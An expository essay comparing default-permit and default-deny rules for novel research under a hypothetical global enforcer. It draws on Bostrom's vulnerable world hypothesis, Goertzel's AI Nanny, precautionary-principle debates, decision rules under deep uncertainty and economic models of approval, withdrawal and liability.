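# Default-Permit and Default-Deny Rules for Novel Research under a Global Enforcer

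## The two default rules and the authority that would apply them

Governments can control dangerous research with either of two default rules. A default-permit rule allows all research except what falls on a list of prohibited dangers. A default-deny rule, also called prior approval, bars research of a defined novel kind until an authority approves it. Most countries use both, in different fields. Some writers on catastrophic risk have argued for a global enforcer, an authority with worldwide power to stop dangerous technology and no other mandate. Such a body would need a default rule for work that nobody has done before, and that rule would apply in every country.

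### One experiment under both rules

Suppose a chemist with a staff of four has an idea for a synthetic polymer that copies itself in warm water. Nobody has made one. The attempt would most likely produce useless sludge, but it could lead to a cheap way of making medicines. There is also some chance, which no one can quantify, that the polymer would keep copying itself in a river.

Under the default-permit regime, the chemist checks the enforcer's list, which includes uranium enrichment and many pathogens but no polymers, and starts work right away. To stop the work, the enforcer's staff must hear about it, gather evidence that it is dangerous and add it to the list, so the burden of proof (the duty to produce the evidence) lies with them. If they are busy or never hear of the project, it continues. They can still order a withdrawal, which means stopping an activity after it has begun, once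 evidence of harm appears, and this works well enough if the polymer is still in the flask.

Under the default-deny rule, the chemist must first apply for permission to make the polymer and then show that it is safe. This is difficult because the obvious way to learn how the polymer behaves is to make some. Under the strictest version of the rule, the chemist may not make it if the enforcer never replies.

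An inattentive authority therefore lets dangerous work go ahead under default-permit (a false approval) and stops or delays harmless or beneficial work under default-deny (a false refusal). False refusals are hard to see because the blocked work never produces the evidence that would expose them. *Permissionless Innovation*, by the policy analyst Adam Thierer (2014), gives the example of the early Internet, whose operators barred commercial use until around 1990. What the ban had prevented became evident only once it ended and online commerce took off.

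The terms "default permit" and "default deny" come from computer security. Marcus Ranum, a firewall designer, listed "Default Permit" first in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). Early network managers blocked the few services they knew to be risky and allowed everything else, so they constantly had to keep up with attackers. Ranum preferred to list what is good. A typical antivirus package of the time tracked more than 75,000 viruses, while his own computer needed about 30 programs, so it made more sense to list the 30 and block the rest.

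Only half of this carries over to research. A list of known dangers will lag behind new ones in a laboratory, as it does on a network. But in research, unlike on a network, harmless experiments probably far outnumber ruinous ones, and nobody can list in advance the safe experiments that no one has thought of yet. Default-deny in science therefore needs people to judge applications rather than a list of what is allowed, and its merits depend a good deal on how well they judge.

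### The four parts of a default rule

"Permit" and "deny" each bundle together several separate choices, and a legislator could make each of them differently.

| Part | What it settles | Default-permit in its pure form | Default-deny in its pure form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty trigger | Which projects count as unprecedented and so need approval | None; a list of known dangers takes its place | Every project of a defined new kind |
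| Burden of proof | Who must produce the evidence | The authority, that the work is dangerous | The applicant, that it is safe |
| Silence rule | What happens if the authority misses its deadline | Nothing; the work is already under way | The project stays forbidden |
| Stage controlled | Whether the rule applies to the idea, the experiment, the publication or the release | Whichever stage the list names | Whichever stage the trigger names |

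The novelty trigger is the hardest of these to draft. All research is new in some respect, so a trigger that applied to everything unprecedented would apply to every doctoral thesis. Researchers could avoid a narrow trigger by relabelling their work. The chemist, for example, could describe the polymer as a variation on a familiar gel.

Public argument focuses mostly on the burden of proof. Thierer uses the term "the permission question" for whether inventors must seek officials' approval before they develop and deploy something. Thierer argues that innovation should go ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that it will bring serious harm, and that society can deal with any problems later. Thierer, an opponent of the precautionary principle, describes it as the opposite position, which allows no innovation until its developers prove that it will cause no harm. Thierer's argument depends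 heavily on the assumption that problems can be fixed later. Most of the examples are consumer technologies such as taxi apps, home rental and wearable sensors, where there is plenty of time to correct a mistake.

Even a strict rule gives no protection if it controls the wrong stage of the work. The polymer becomes dangerous when somebody makes it, but other work becomes dangerous when somebody publishes it or merely thinks of it. For frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones, a rule could require a licence to train a model or to release it.

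Working laws mix the parts freely. The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) governs laboratory work with genetically modified microbes, and it contains something close to the whole range. A laboratory must notify the national authority before it uses its premises for such work at all. It then assesses its own project and places it in one of four risk classes; in case of doubt the stricter protective measures apply, unless the authority agrees that the evidence justifies milder ones. What follows depends on the class:

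- Class 1 work, of no or negligible risk, needs no further notice. The laboratory keeps its assessment on file.
- Class 2 work, of low risk, needs a notification. If the premises have never housed work of that class or higher, the laboratory must wait 45 days, and may then begin if it has heard no objection. If they have, and any consent requirements are met, it may begin at once.
- Class 3 and class 4 work, of moderate and high risk, needs written consent. The authority has 45 or 90 days to decide, depending on the history of the premises, and the clock stops while it waits for information it has requested.

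If the authority does not act on a file, class 2 work can start but class 3 work cannot. Under the European Union's rules, the authority may also suspend or terminate any of this work if new information changes the assessment of the risk. The class 2 waiting period depends on whether the work is new to the building, but a method new to the world gets no special treatment unless it also raises the risk class.

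American rules for testing new drugs on people combine the parts differently. The sponsor must file first and supply the data, as under default-deny. But according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives it, even if the agency has not replied, unless it imposes a "clinical hold". FDA's *IND Application Procedures* explains that such a hold can delay a proposed study or suspend one in progress. Under a rule like this the chemist would wait a month, whereas under the European class 3 rule the chemist might wait 90 days or longer and still have no right to begin.

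The two regimes are therefore the ends of a range. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) acknowledges that many hybrids lie between them but maintains that what matters is which end the starting position is closer to. The starting position does matter, but for a given project the silence rule may matter more than anything else in the statute.

### Why anyone proposes a global enforcer

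The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case for worldwide powers of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one so far more through luck than through careful policy.

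The main illustration is a counterfactual called "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In the counterfactual, it needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government ban on nuclear physics would have left expelled students guessing at the reason, and some would have guessed right. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery independently. In the version Bostrom describes as optimistic, confiscating glass and batteries would have required informants, police raids and severe penalties, and would probably have begun only after several cities had been destroyed.

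Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, no dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means a loss at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

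If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, a general defence needs two capacities that the world lacks. One is preventive policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom sketches a system of wearable cameras and microphones and estimates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The other is global governance strong enough to bind states even against their security interests. Both would have to exist in advance, because a discovery could be misused within days or hours. Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government guided by a bad ideology might never permit a correction. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* does not judge whether the whole package would be worth having.

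More modest measures would help, such as background checks in certain biological laboratories, licences for amateur biotechnology, or a rule that a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order so that nobody needs a synthesis machine at home. Bostrom recommends starting with steps like these, but he thinks they would protect against only some kinds of possible disasters, and perhaps only for a time.

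None of this settles which default the enforcer should adopt. The policing Bostrom has in mind targets acts that a very large majority already strongly condemns, which sounds like a list of known dangers. Bostrom expects that, with both capacities in place, most vulnerabilities would be manageable and research could safely continue. A complete halt to invention would do so much harm that it would itself amount to an existential catastrophe.

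Prior approval best fits the category that Bostrom calls "Type-0", in which a technology carries a hidden risk and causes disaster without anyone intending harm. His example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into strange matter. But by Bostrom's definition, the people in charge of a Type-0 technology would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, because they would wrongly believe that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. An authority that shared their belief would approve the work, so it could help only if it knew something they did not or demanded more evidence than they would. Similarly, in Bostrom's urn metaphor, trying to slow down the dangerous balls makes no sense if the colour of each ball is a complete surprise, so he gives the balls textures that hint at their colour. A rule that requires approval for novel research assumes that novelty is a similar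 hint of danger.

### A version run by a machine

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes that the enforcer be a software system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. Its built-in goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its other goals, avoiding actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose, and ceding control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Its control would be temporary because its purpose is to delay the "Singularity", a runaway advance in machine intelligence, until people understand how to make it go well.

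Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and that human monitors will fall further behind. He also argues that a mildly superhuman guardian should be easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that reliably does good. His remaining premise is a value judgement that a permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable. The later journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), also considers a guardian designed to prevent the Singularity permanently.

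The AI Nanny would have a broader job than a global enforcer, since it would also be ordered to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, but it shares the enforcer's central problem. Asked how it would recognise a technology capable of outwitting it, Goertzel replies that it would be far cleverer than the people it watched, like a person supervising chimps. That may answer the worry about concealment, but it is less convincing for the polymer. If the chemistry is unknown, a cleverer reader of the application doesn't know it either, and somebody has to run the experiment. Goertzel replies only "Oops" to the objection that people might notice a fatal flaw in the scheme after switching it on.

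### Risk and deep uncertainty

Whether the enforcer should wait for evidence depends on the kind of ignorance it faces. Suppose a laboratory has run the same centrifuge 10,000 times and the rotor has failed four times. The chance of failure is about 0.0004 per run, and if a failure costs $50,000, the expected loss is $20 per run. The laboratory can compare that with the price of a better rotor. This is a case of risk, because the possible outcomes are known and their probabilities can be defended.

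Deep uncertainty is a state in which no one can defend a single probability for the outcomes, or even list them all. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines uncertainty as deep when experts or interested parties do not know, or do not agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how the system works, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the results.

Bostrom recounts a bomb test that shows how easily people mistake deep uncertainty for risk. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the device would contribute. The other contributed more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Their range allowed only for errors within their model, which was itself wrong. Bostrom thinks it lucky that this calculation failed rather than the earlier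 one on whether the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

The chemist's application meets all three of RAND's conditions for deep uncertainty. There is no record of similar polymers from which to estimate a failure rate, there is no agreed model of how this one would behave in a river, and reasonable people would disagree about how much cheap medicine would justify a small, unmeasured chance of ruin. Does such deep uncertainty favour prior approval? And what would science lose if a single authority required prior approval for novel work everywhere?

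## The philosophical argument from deep uncertainty

The argument for making researchers ask first, when nobody can estimate the danger, has four steps:

1. A list of prohibited dangers can name only dangers that somebody has already recognised.
2. Some future technologies will be dangerous in ways that nobody has recognised.
3. One of them might destroy civilization, and then no one could add it to the list.
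4. The authority must therefore examine unprecedented work before it begins.

The first two steps are hard to deny, but they apply equally to toys. A regulator who overlooks a dangerous toy can recall it and write a better rule, whereas an enforcer who overlooks a catastrophic experiment cannot correct the mistake. In addition to the first three steps, the conclusion requires that examiners would recognise at least some of the dangers missing from the list, and that making everybody wait would not itself cause a disaster.

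### The precautionary principle

Philosophers and lawyers mostly discuss this argument as the precautionary principle, roughly "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses the plural because writers have turned the slogan into many things, including decision rules, standards of evidence and procedures.

Versions of the precautionary principle vary in strength. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 came close to default-deny. It stated that where people do not fully understand the potential adverse effects, "the activities should not proceed". The Rio Declaration of 1992 was milder, stating that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists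 drew up in 1998, moved the burden of proof to whoever proposes the activity.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, sets out four versions that another legal scholar, Richard Stewart, had distinguished. Applied to the chemist's self-copying polymer, they would work roughly like this:

- **Nonpreclusion:** the enforcer may regulate the polymer even though no one has proved it harmful.
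- **Margin of safety:** the chemist may make it, but only in amounts below those at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
- **Best available technology:** the chemist must use the best containment there is, unless the chemist can show that the polymer poses no appreciable risk.
- **Prohibitory:** the chemist may not make it at all without showing that.

Only the prohibitory version amounts to default-deny, and even it applies only to activities with an uncertain potential for substantial harm, so somebody must first have suggested a harm. A rule triggered by novelty would also cover work that nobody has suggested could be harmful. Many defenders of precaution would not go that far. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster rejects precautions against "any dreamed-up catastrophe" and requires a feared disaster to meet some minimum standard of plausibility. An unrecognised danger cannot meet that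 standard, because nobody has described it. Default-deny for novel research therefore needs a stronger argument than the ordinary case for precaution.

### Ruin by repetition

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reserve the principle for what insurers call ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, and only where the harm could spread through the whole system. They argue that someone who keeps accepting a tiny chance of ruin for the same reason is certain to be ruined eventually.

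Suppose that each novel project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending civilization. Proceeding with any one of them looks reasonable, but the chance of surviving 100,000 of them is 0.99999^100,000, or about 37 per cent. Taleb and colleagues use 1 in 10,000 as their example of a small risk, and at that rate the chance of survival falls to about 37 per cent after only 10,000 projects.

The same arithmetic applies to default-deny if the reviewers are fallible. The last column assumes that they stop three in ten of the ruinous projects:

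| Novel projects | Survival without review | Survival with review |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.09% |

Review delays ruin, but any regime that lets a constant share of ruinous projects through will eventually end in it. To avoid that, the world would have to stop novel research or make the risk per project keep falling. If each batch of 100,000 projects carried half the risk of the one before, civilization would have about a 14 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely without review and a 25 per cent chance with it. The risk would fall like that only if people developed defences, which come largely from research.

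Taleb and colleagues answer the objection that nothing has gone wrong so far by pointing out that nobody calls Russian roulette safe because the last player lived. That is fair for a short record, but a long record is some evidence of safety. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in n independent trials, its chance per trial is probably below 3 in n. If the world has completed 10 million projects without ruin, the average chance of ruin per project was probably below 3 in 10 million, and an estimate of 1 in 100,000 is much too high. The record may make past research look safer than it was, since nobody would be left to count in a world where a project had gone wrong. It is also weak evidence about kinds of work that nobody has tried.

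### When approval is worth its cost

The enforcer can compare the harm that review prevents with the good that it blocks. Approval wins when

p · s · D > (1 − p)(f · b + d)

where p is the chance that a project is ruinous, s is the share of ruinous projects that reviewers stop, and D is the size of the loss. On the other side, f is the false refusal rate (the share of harmless projects that reviewers turn down), b is the benefit of a harmless project and d is the cost of delaying it.

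Let the benefit of one harmless project be 1. Suppose that reviewers stop 30 per cent of ruinous projects and refuse 5 per cent of harmless ones, that delay causes a loss of 0.05, and that losing civilization is as bad as losing the benefits of 100 million harmless projects. These numbers are only illustrative, and the accuracy of real reviewers is an empirical question. The left side is 30 million × p. The right side is about 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, since p is small enough to treat 1 − p as 1. The two sides are equal when p is 0.1 divided by 30 million, or about 1 in 300 million.

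Nobody could show that the polymer's chance of ending civilization is below 1 in 300 million. This result does not depend much on the exact inputs. The break-even chance would be 1 in 30 million if review did ten times as much harm to science, or if reviewers stopped only 3 per cent of ruinous projects. The historical record could not settle the matter either, since by the rule of thumb above it would take about 900 million projects without ruin to put the average chance below 1 in 300 million.

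But the calculation proves too much, because it would require the enforcer to review practically everything. Nobody could show that an ordinary doctoral project in soil chemistry falls below 1 in 300 million either. The same reasoning could also support a total ban on novel work, which does better than review once p exceeds about 1 in 80 million, because reviewers miss seven in ten of the ruinous projects. Review is the best of the three policies only if p lies between those two figures, and someone who cannot estimate p has no reason to think it does.

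### When the refused project is the cure

The calculation assumes that the most a refusal can lose is one ordinary benefit. But suppose a lethal virus will escape from a laboratory in ten years, and an untried way of making vaccines would stop it. If the enforcer forbids the vaccine work, the loss is D.

Let g be the chance that a refused project would have averted a catastrophe of this size. Each false refusal now costs b plus g times D, so approval wins when

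p · s · D > f · (b + g · D) + d

With the same numbers as before, p has to exceed g/6 plus 1 in 300 million. Unless g is very small, the second term hardly matters and the condition reduces to p · s > g · f. The size of the catastrophe nearly cancels out because it is now at stake on both sides. If g is 1 in a million, p must exceed about 1 in 6 million, about fifty times the earlier threshold.

The 6 is s divided by f, which means reviewers are six times as likely to stop a ruinous project as a protective one. If they did no better than chance, p would have to exceed g. Delay also raises the threshold. If one in 20 of the approved protective projects arrived too late to help, p would have to exceed about a third of g. A total ban does better than review only if p is more than about 1.4 times g.

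Nobody can estimate g any better than p. Deep uncertainty seemed to favour requiring approval only because the first calculation included unknown dangers but left out unknown rescues.

Taleb and colleagues have a partial answer. They compare using genetically modified crops against famine to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, and argue that adding a risky technology is a mistake when simpler remedies exist. For hunger they propose, among other things, that the United States turn less of its maize into fuel. This is a good reply where there is a simpler remedy, but there may be none for an engineered virus.

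Some defenders of default-deny rules treat the cost of ruin as infinite because ruin is permanent, so any chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But if refusing a project also carries some chance of ruin, both options have an infinite expected cost and the comparison gives no answer. If the enforcer instead treats the loss as very large but finite, it can at least ask which policy makes ruin less likely.

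Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risk, so that defences arrive first if possible. A rule that restricts research simply because it is new slows both kinds of technology.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein makes the same complaint about precaution in general. He argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle, which demands regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, forbids every course of action, including inaction. Extensive testing protects patients from bad medicines but also keeps them from getting good ones. A ban on nuclear power would probably mean burning more coal. When American regulators tried to ban asbestos, some of the substitutes were also suspected carcinogens. Sunstein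 thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one risk at a time and care more about losses than forgone gains.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that few people hold the principle Sunstein attacks, since most versions apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. It also describes the philosopher Daniel Steel's version, which addresses the problem directly. Steel starts from the rule that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. To apply it, a regulator must specify a harm, the amount of evidence that triggers action, and a precaution. With these specified, the principle must not also forbid the precaution, a requirement Steel calls consistency. Among the precautions that meet this requirement, the regulator should choose the cheapest, which Steel calls efficiency.

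Suppose the enforcer defines the harm as the end of civilization and counts any conceivable possibility as sufficient evidence. The rule then forbids the polymer, but it also forbids the approval system, which could conceivably block a vital cure. Under Steel's procedure, the enforcer must use the least demanding standard of evidence that avoids this contradiction. A natural candidate is a plausible mechanism for the harm. The polymer meets this standard because it copies itself and so could spread, but novelty alone is not enough. Efficiency might then favour a containment rule over a permit. Steel's reply therefore defends precaution against Sunstein's objection, but it does not justify a default-deny rule for all unprecedented work.

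Steel also reviewed cases that critics cite as excessive precaution, and found that regulators had often done nothing, or something mild and easily reversed, such as requiring a warning label on products containing saccharin. This is good evidence that governments more often act too late than too early. However, a worldwide permit system for novel science would be far more restrictive than a warning label.

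The enforcer itself is a further difficulty. Taleb and colleagues argue that preventing harm by adding interventions is unjustified and dangerous, because the side effects may create the risk the intervention was supposed to remove. They prefer removing the source of danger or putting up barriers that keep mistakes local. Refusing a permit fits that advice much better than building an untested authority whose mistakes would apply in every country.

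### Four decision rules

Some philosophers hope to avoid estimating p and g by using a decision rule that needs no probabilities. The table gives the value of each policy for one project, in the same units as before. The figures for review are averages over the reviewers' successes and mistakes.

| Policy | Ordinary project | Ruinous project | Protective project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 1 | −100 million | 1 |
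| Review first | 0.9 | −70 million | −5 million |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | −100 million |

The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest **expected value**, which is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. This requires values for p and g. One way to supply them is to treat possibilities as equally likely when no evidence separates them, and the philosopher Greg Bognar has compared precaution with such a rule. If p equals g, review has the highest expected value, because p is then more than g/6 and less than 1.4 times g. But equal odds are an assumption about the world, and a convenient one here. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson warns that inventing probabilities this way creates an "illusion of control".

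**Maximin** means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Read literally, it ranks all three policies equally, because even under review, the reviewers could miss a ruinous project and civilization could end. Review wins only if its worst outcome is taken to be an average, −70 million, compared with −100 million for the other two policies. Calculating that average requires an estimate of the reviewers' accuracy.

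Maximin is also too cautious as a general rule. Given a choice between a policy that yields 7 or 6 and one that yields 15 or 5, it selects the first even if the 15 is 99 per cent likely. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricted it, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

- Decision-makers have no knowledge of the likelihoods, or only very insecure knowledge.
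- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) reports that philosophers increasingly defend principles of this type, which apply only to catastrophes. The enforcer's case easily meets the first condition. It also meets the third, since permitting everything could end in ruin. Whether it meets the second is doubtful, because people might accept the loss of one polymer but not the loss of a large part of all future medicine. Review also cannot guarantee an acceptable minimum, because ruinous projects can slip through. The fourth condition excludes dangers that nobody can describe, which are the ones default-deny is supposed to catch. *There is no core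 to precaution* rejects Gardiner's whole approach and argues, from examples of how navigators practise caution, that no single decision rule captures precaution.

**Minimax regret** selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from the policy that would have been best in hindsight. The largest regret is about 100 million for permitting, about the same for refusing everything, and 70 million for review, so this rule also selects review. Unlike maximin, it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

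Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different choices, each of which could be called cautious. Hansson imagines a dying lake that iron acetate might save, although the chemical would harm animals that drink the water. Someone using maximin would leave the lake alone, because the worst outcome of treating it is a dead lake and poisoned animals. Someone using minimax regret would treat it, because neglecting a lake that could have been saved is a bigger mistake than treating one in vain.

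**Imprecise probabilities** replace a single estimate with a range. Suppose the enforcer's advisers can say only that p and g each lie between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Under a criterion proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, a policy is admissible if it has the highest expected value on at least one set of probabilities within the range. All three policies are admissible here. Permitting is best if g is near the top of the range and p near the bottom, refusing everything is best in the reverse case, and review is best if they are about equal.

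In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Rush Stewart (2025) discusses applying precaution only at a second step, to choose among the policies that remain. One way is to select the policy with the best worst-case expected value. For permitting, the worst case is p at its maximum of 1 in 100,000, which gives an expected value of about −1,000. Refusing everything also scores −1,000, and review scores about −750, so review is selected. But this result depends on the advisers' guess about g. If the upper limit on g were 1 in 10,000, review would score about −1,200 and permitting would be selected instead.

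Other forms of caution about risk have the same limit. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) argues that when a policy affects future people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, worse outcomes should get extra weight, while better ones still count. In the first calculation, an enforcer following this advice would require approval at a somewhat lower p. But if either permission or refusal can lead to catastrophe, the extra weight applies to both, and the enforcer should still pick the policy with the lower total chance of catastrophe.

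Anyone who wants avoiding catastrophe to override everything else also faces a logical difficulty. The philosopher Martin Peterson proved in 2006 that precaution, stated as a formal rule, conflicts with other reasonable principles of choice. Defenders of precaution replied that the proof did not cover deep uncertainty or values that people cannot compare. Stewart extends the proof to both. In the simplest version, the precautionary rule holds that an option is unacceptable if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to end in catastrophe. Anyone who thinks a large enough benefit could make such an option acceptable, even once, contradicts the rule. Stewart takes no position on versions of precaution that are not decision rules.

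### Is novelty a sign of danger?

The case for requiring approval now depends on whether novel work is more likely to be ruinous than protective, and whether reviewers can tell the difference. Bostrom's urn analogy makes it seem plausible that ruin is more likely by treating invention as a series of blind draws, but critics have disputed the analogy on several grounds.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post on Bostrom's paper, objects to the choice of examples. He worries that "bad cases make bad law" and thinks it may be very hard to weigh unlikely, extreme scenarios that favour more governance against equally unlikely ones that favour less. The problem of p and g therefore applies to the enforcer itself. Hanson had also seen no data series showing that small groups were becoming more destructive. This is a fair point about terrorism, but it is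 less relevant to accidental catastrophes, where prior approval fits best. Data on past harms would also give no warning of a disaster that can happen only once.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that the urn is too crude a model because technologies build on one another. He thinks experts could map possible technologies and locate the dangerous ones in advance, much as a good mechanic can find the fault in a car without examining every part. If this worked, the first step of the argument for default-deny would fail, because a list could include dangerous technologies before anyone had built them.

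Lists can already do that to some extent. Bostrom advises against working on laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs, and on forms of geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate. A map would make the list longer and better but not complete, because it would be least reliable for discoveries only loosely connected to present knowledge, which are the ones that worry supporters of default-deny. Ćirković replies that sceptics must prove the mapping impossible, which is a demanding standard.

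In Bostrom's account, vulnerabilities can open and close. A weapon that anyone can make stops being a threat to civilization once a cheap defence exists, so whether an invention is ruinous depends partly on what people have invented before it. A reviewer who considers one application at a time could easily miss this.

Justifying prior approval would take a positive reason to think that a particular kind of work is much more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one, together with reviewers who can pick out the bad projects. Ignorance is not such a reason, and neither is the finality of a single mistake, because refusing the wrong project could be equally final. Default-deny may help reviewers pick out the bad projects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alessandra Arcuri's argument that applicants who must demonstrate safety have an incentive to gather evidence about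 it, whereas people whose work is presumed safe may prefer not to look.

The best candidate for the first is the test that Taleb and colleagues use. They argue that scientists can often tell whether a harm would spread without knowing what the harm would be. They class genetically modified crops as dangerous because the plants can cross with wild relatives, but not small amounts of nuclear power, because the damage from an accident would stay local. Their verdict on crops is disputable, and software and ideas spread too, so the test would need careful drafting. But it gives sensible answers for the chemist. The enforcer would examine a polymer that can copy itself in river water before allowing anyone to make it, and would leave alone an equally novel polymer that cannot copy itself unaided. It could do this under a default-permit regime by adding to its list one entry that prohibits self-copying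 chemicals without a permit.

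## Economic models of approval, withdrawal and liability

Suppose a new product can be on sale for two years. It yields a benefit of 1 each year if it is good and causes a loss of 5 each year if it is bad. It has a 10 per cent chance of being bad. Either a year of sales or a year of laboratory tests would reveal which it is, but nobody could buy it during the tests.

If the regulator releases the product now, the first year has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. If the regulator can then withdraw a bad product, the second year is worth another 0.9, for a total of 1.3. Testing first gives up the first year's sales and is worth 0.9. But if nobody can withdraw the product, the second year is also worth 0.4, and releasing it now is worth 0.8, less than testing first.

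| Policy | Withdrawal possible | Withdrawal impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Test first | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The risk is the same in both columns, and the best policy differs only because a mistake is permanent in one of them. Releasing now is better if the chance of a bad product is below 1 in 6 when the product can be withdrawn, or below 1 in 11 when it cannot.

To justify the delay of testing first, the laboratory would also have to catch more than 80 per cent of bad products. If it caught only half, testing first would be worth 0.65, which is less than releasing the product irrevocably.

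Economists have developed this comparison in more realistic models, mostly with medicines, aircraft and software in mind.

### Three cutoffs

Evidence usually builds up gradually. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, follow a regulator's belief that an activity is good, expressed as a probability. Before release, the firm pays for experiments, and each result moves the belief up or down. After release, evidence keeps arriving from ordinary use. It costs nothing to collect, but society bears the harm if the activity is bad. An ideal planner would use three cutoffs:

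- **Abandon:** if the belief falls to the lowest cutoff, stop the research.
- **Withdraw:** if the activity is already under way and the belief falls to the middle cutoff, end it.
- **Adopt:** if the belief rises to the highest cutoff, release.

When the belief about a product lies between the middle and highest cutoffs, the product can stay on the market if it is already there, but it needs more tests if it is still in the laboratory.

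The withdrawal cutoff has a simple formula. The planner withdraws when the odds that the activity is good fall to

(yearly harm if bad ÷ yearly benefit if good) × k

where k is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller when evidence from use arrives faster. In the opening example the harm is five times the benefit. If use taught nothing, k would be 1, and the planner would withdraw the product at odds of 5 to 1, a belief of about 83 per cent. Below that, the product does more harm than good on average. If k is a third, the planner waits until the belief has fallen to about 63 per cent, because the next batch of evidence may be reassuring and withdrawal is final.

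An unregulated firm would ignore all three cutoffs. Henry and colleagues assume that the firm earns the same whether its product is good or bad, because buyers cannot interpret the technical evidence. Tests would only cost it money and postpone sales, so it would release the product at once and never withdraw it.

Under authorisation, the regulator sets the cutoffs for adoption and withdrawal, but the firm pays for the research and decides when to abandon it. If most of the benefit goes to people who never pay the firm, as with a vaccine that also protects the unvaccinated, the firm gives up too early. The regulator cannot order it to continue, but can make success easier by setting both cutoffs below the planner's. Lowering them slightly does little harm, and the extra research it encourages is valuable.

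The opposite problem arises when the firm captures nearly all the benefit. It would also profit from a bad product, so it spends too long on unpromising ideas. A regulator with no other tool should then set stricter cutoffs than the planner's. A regulator who can also make the firm pay for harm can keep the planner's cutoffs and use liability to discourage work on unpromising ideas. With every tool available, the best approval standard is therefore sometimes more lenient than the planner's but never stricter.

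"Lenient" here is relative to a planner who might demand years of tests. Henry and colleagues argue that real regulators behave roughly as the model predicts. Their example of lenient certification is the Boeing 737 MAX, which American regulators certified 394 days after its first flight. The authorities grounded it after two fatal crashes, so the model's fit with practice gives little reason to think the practice is good.

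The argument for leniency also applies poorly to a global enforcer. Henry and colleagues note that a regulator who could subsidise research would have less need to be lenient. The enforcer has no mandate to subsidise research, but it also has no mandate to encourage research by other means, including leniency. A body accountable only for disasters would tend to set its cutoffs too high.

### When undoing is expensive or impossible

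Without the option of withdrawal, the middle cutoff disappears. The regulator then faces the problem, studied by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, of whether to abandon, keep testing or adopt for good. Since no one can correct a bad release, the regulator should generally ask for more evidence beforehand.

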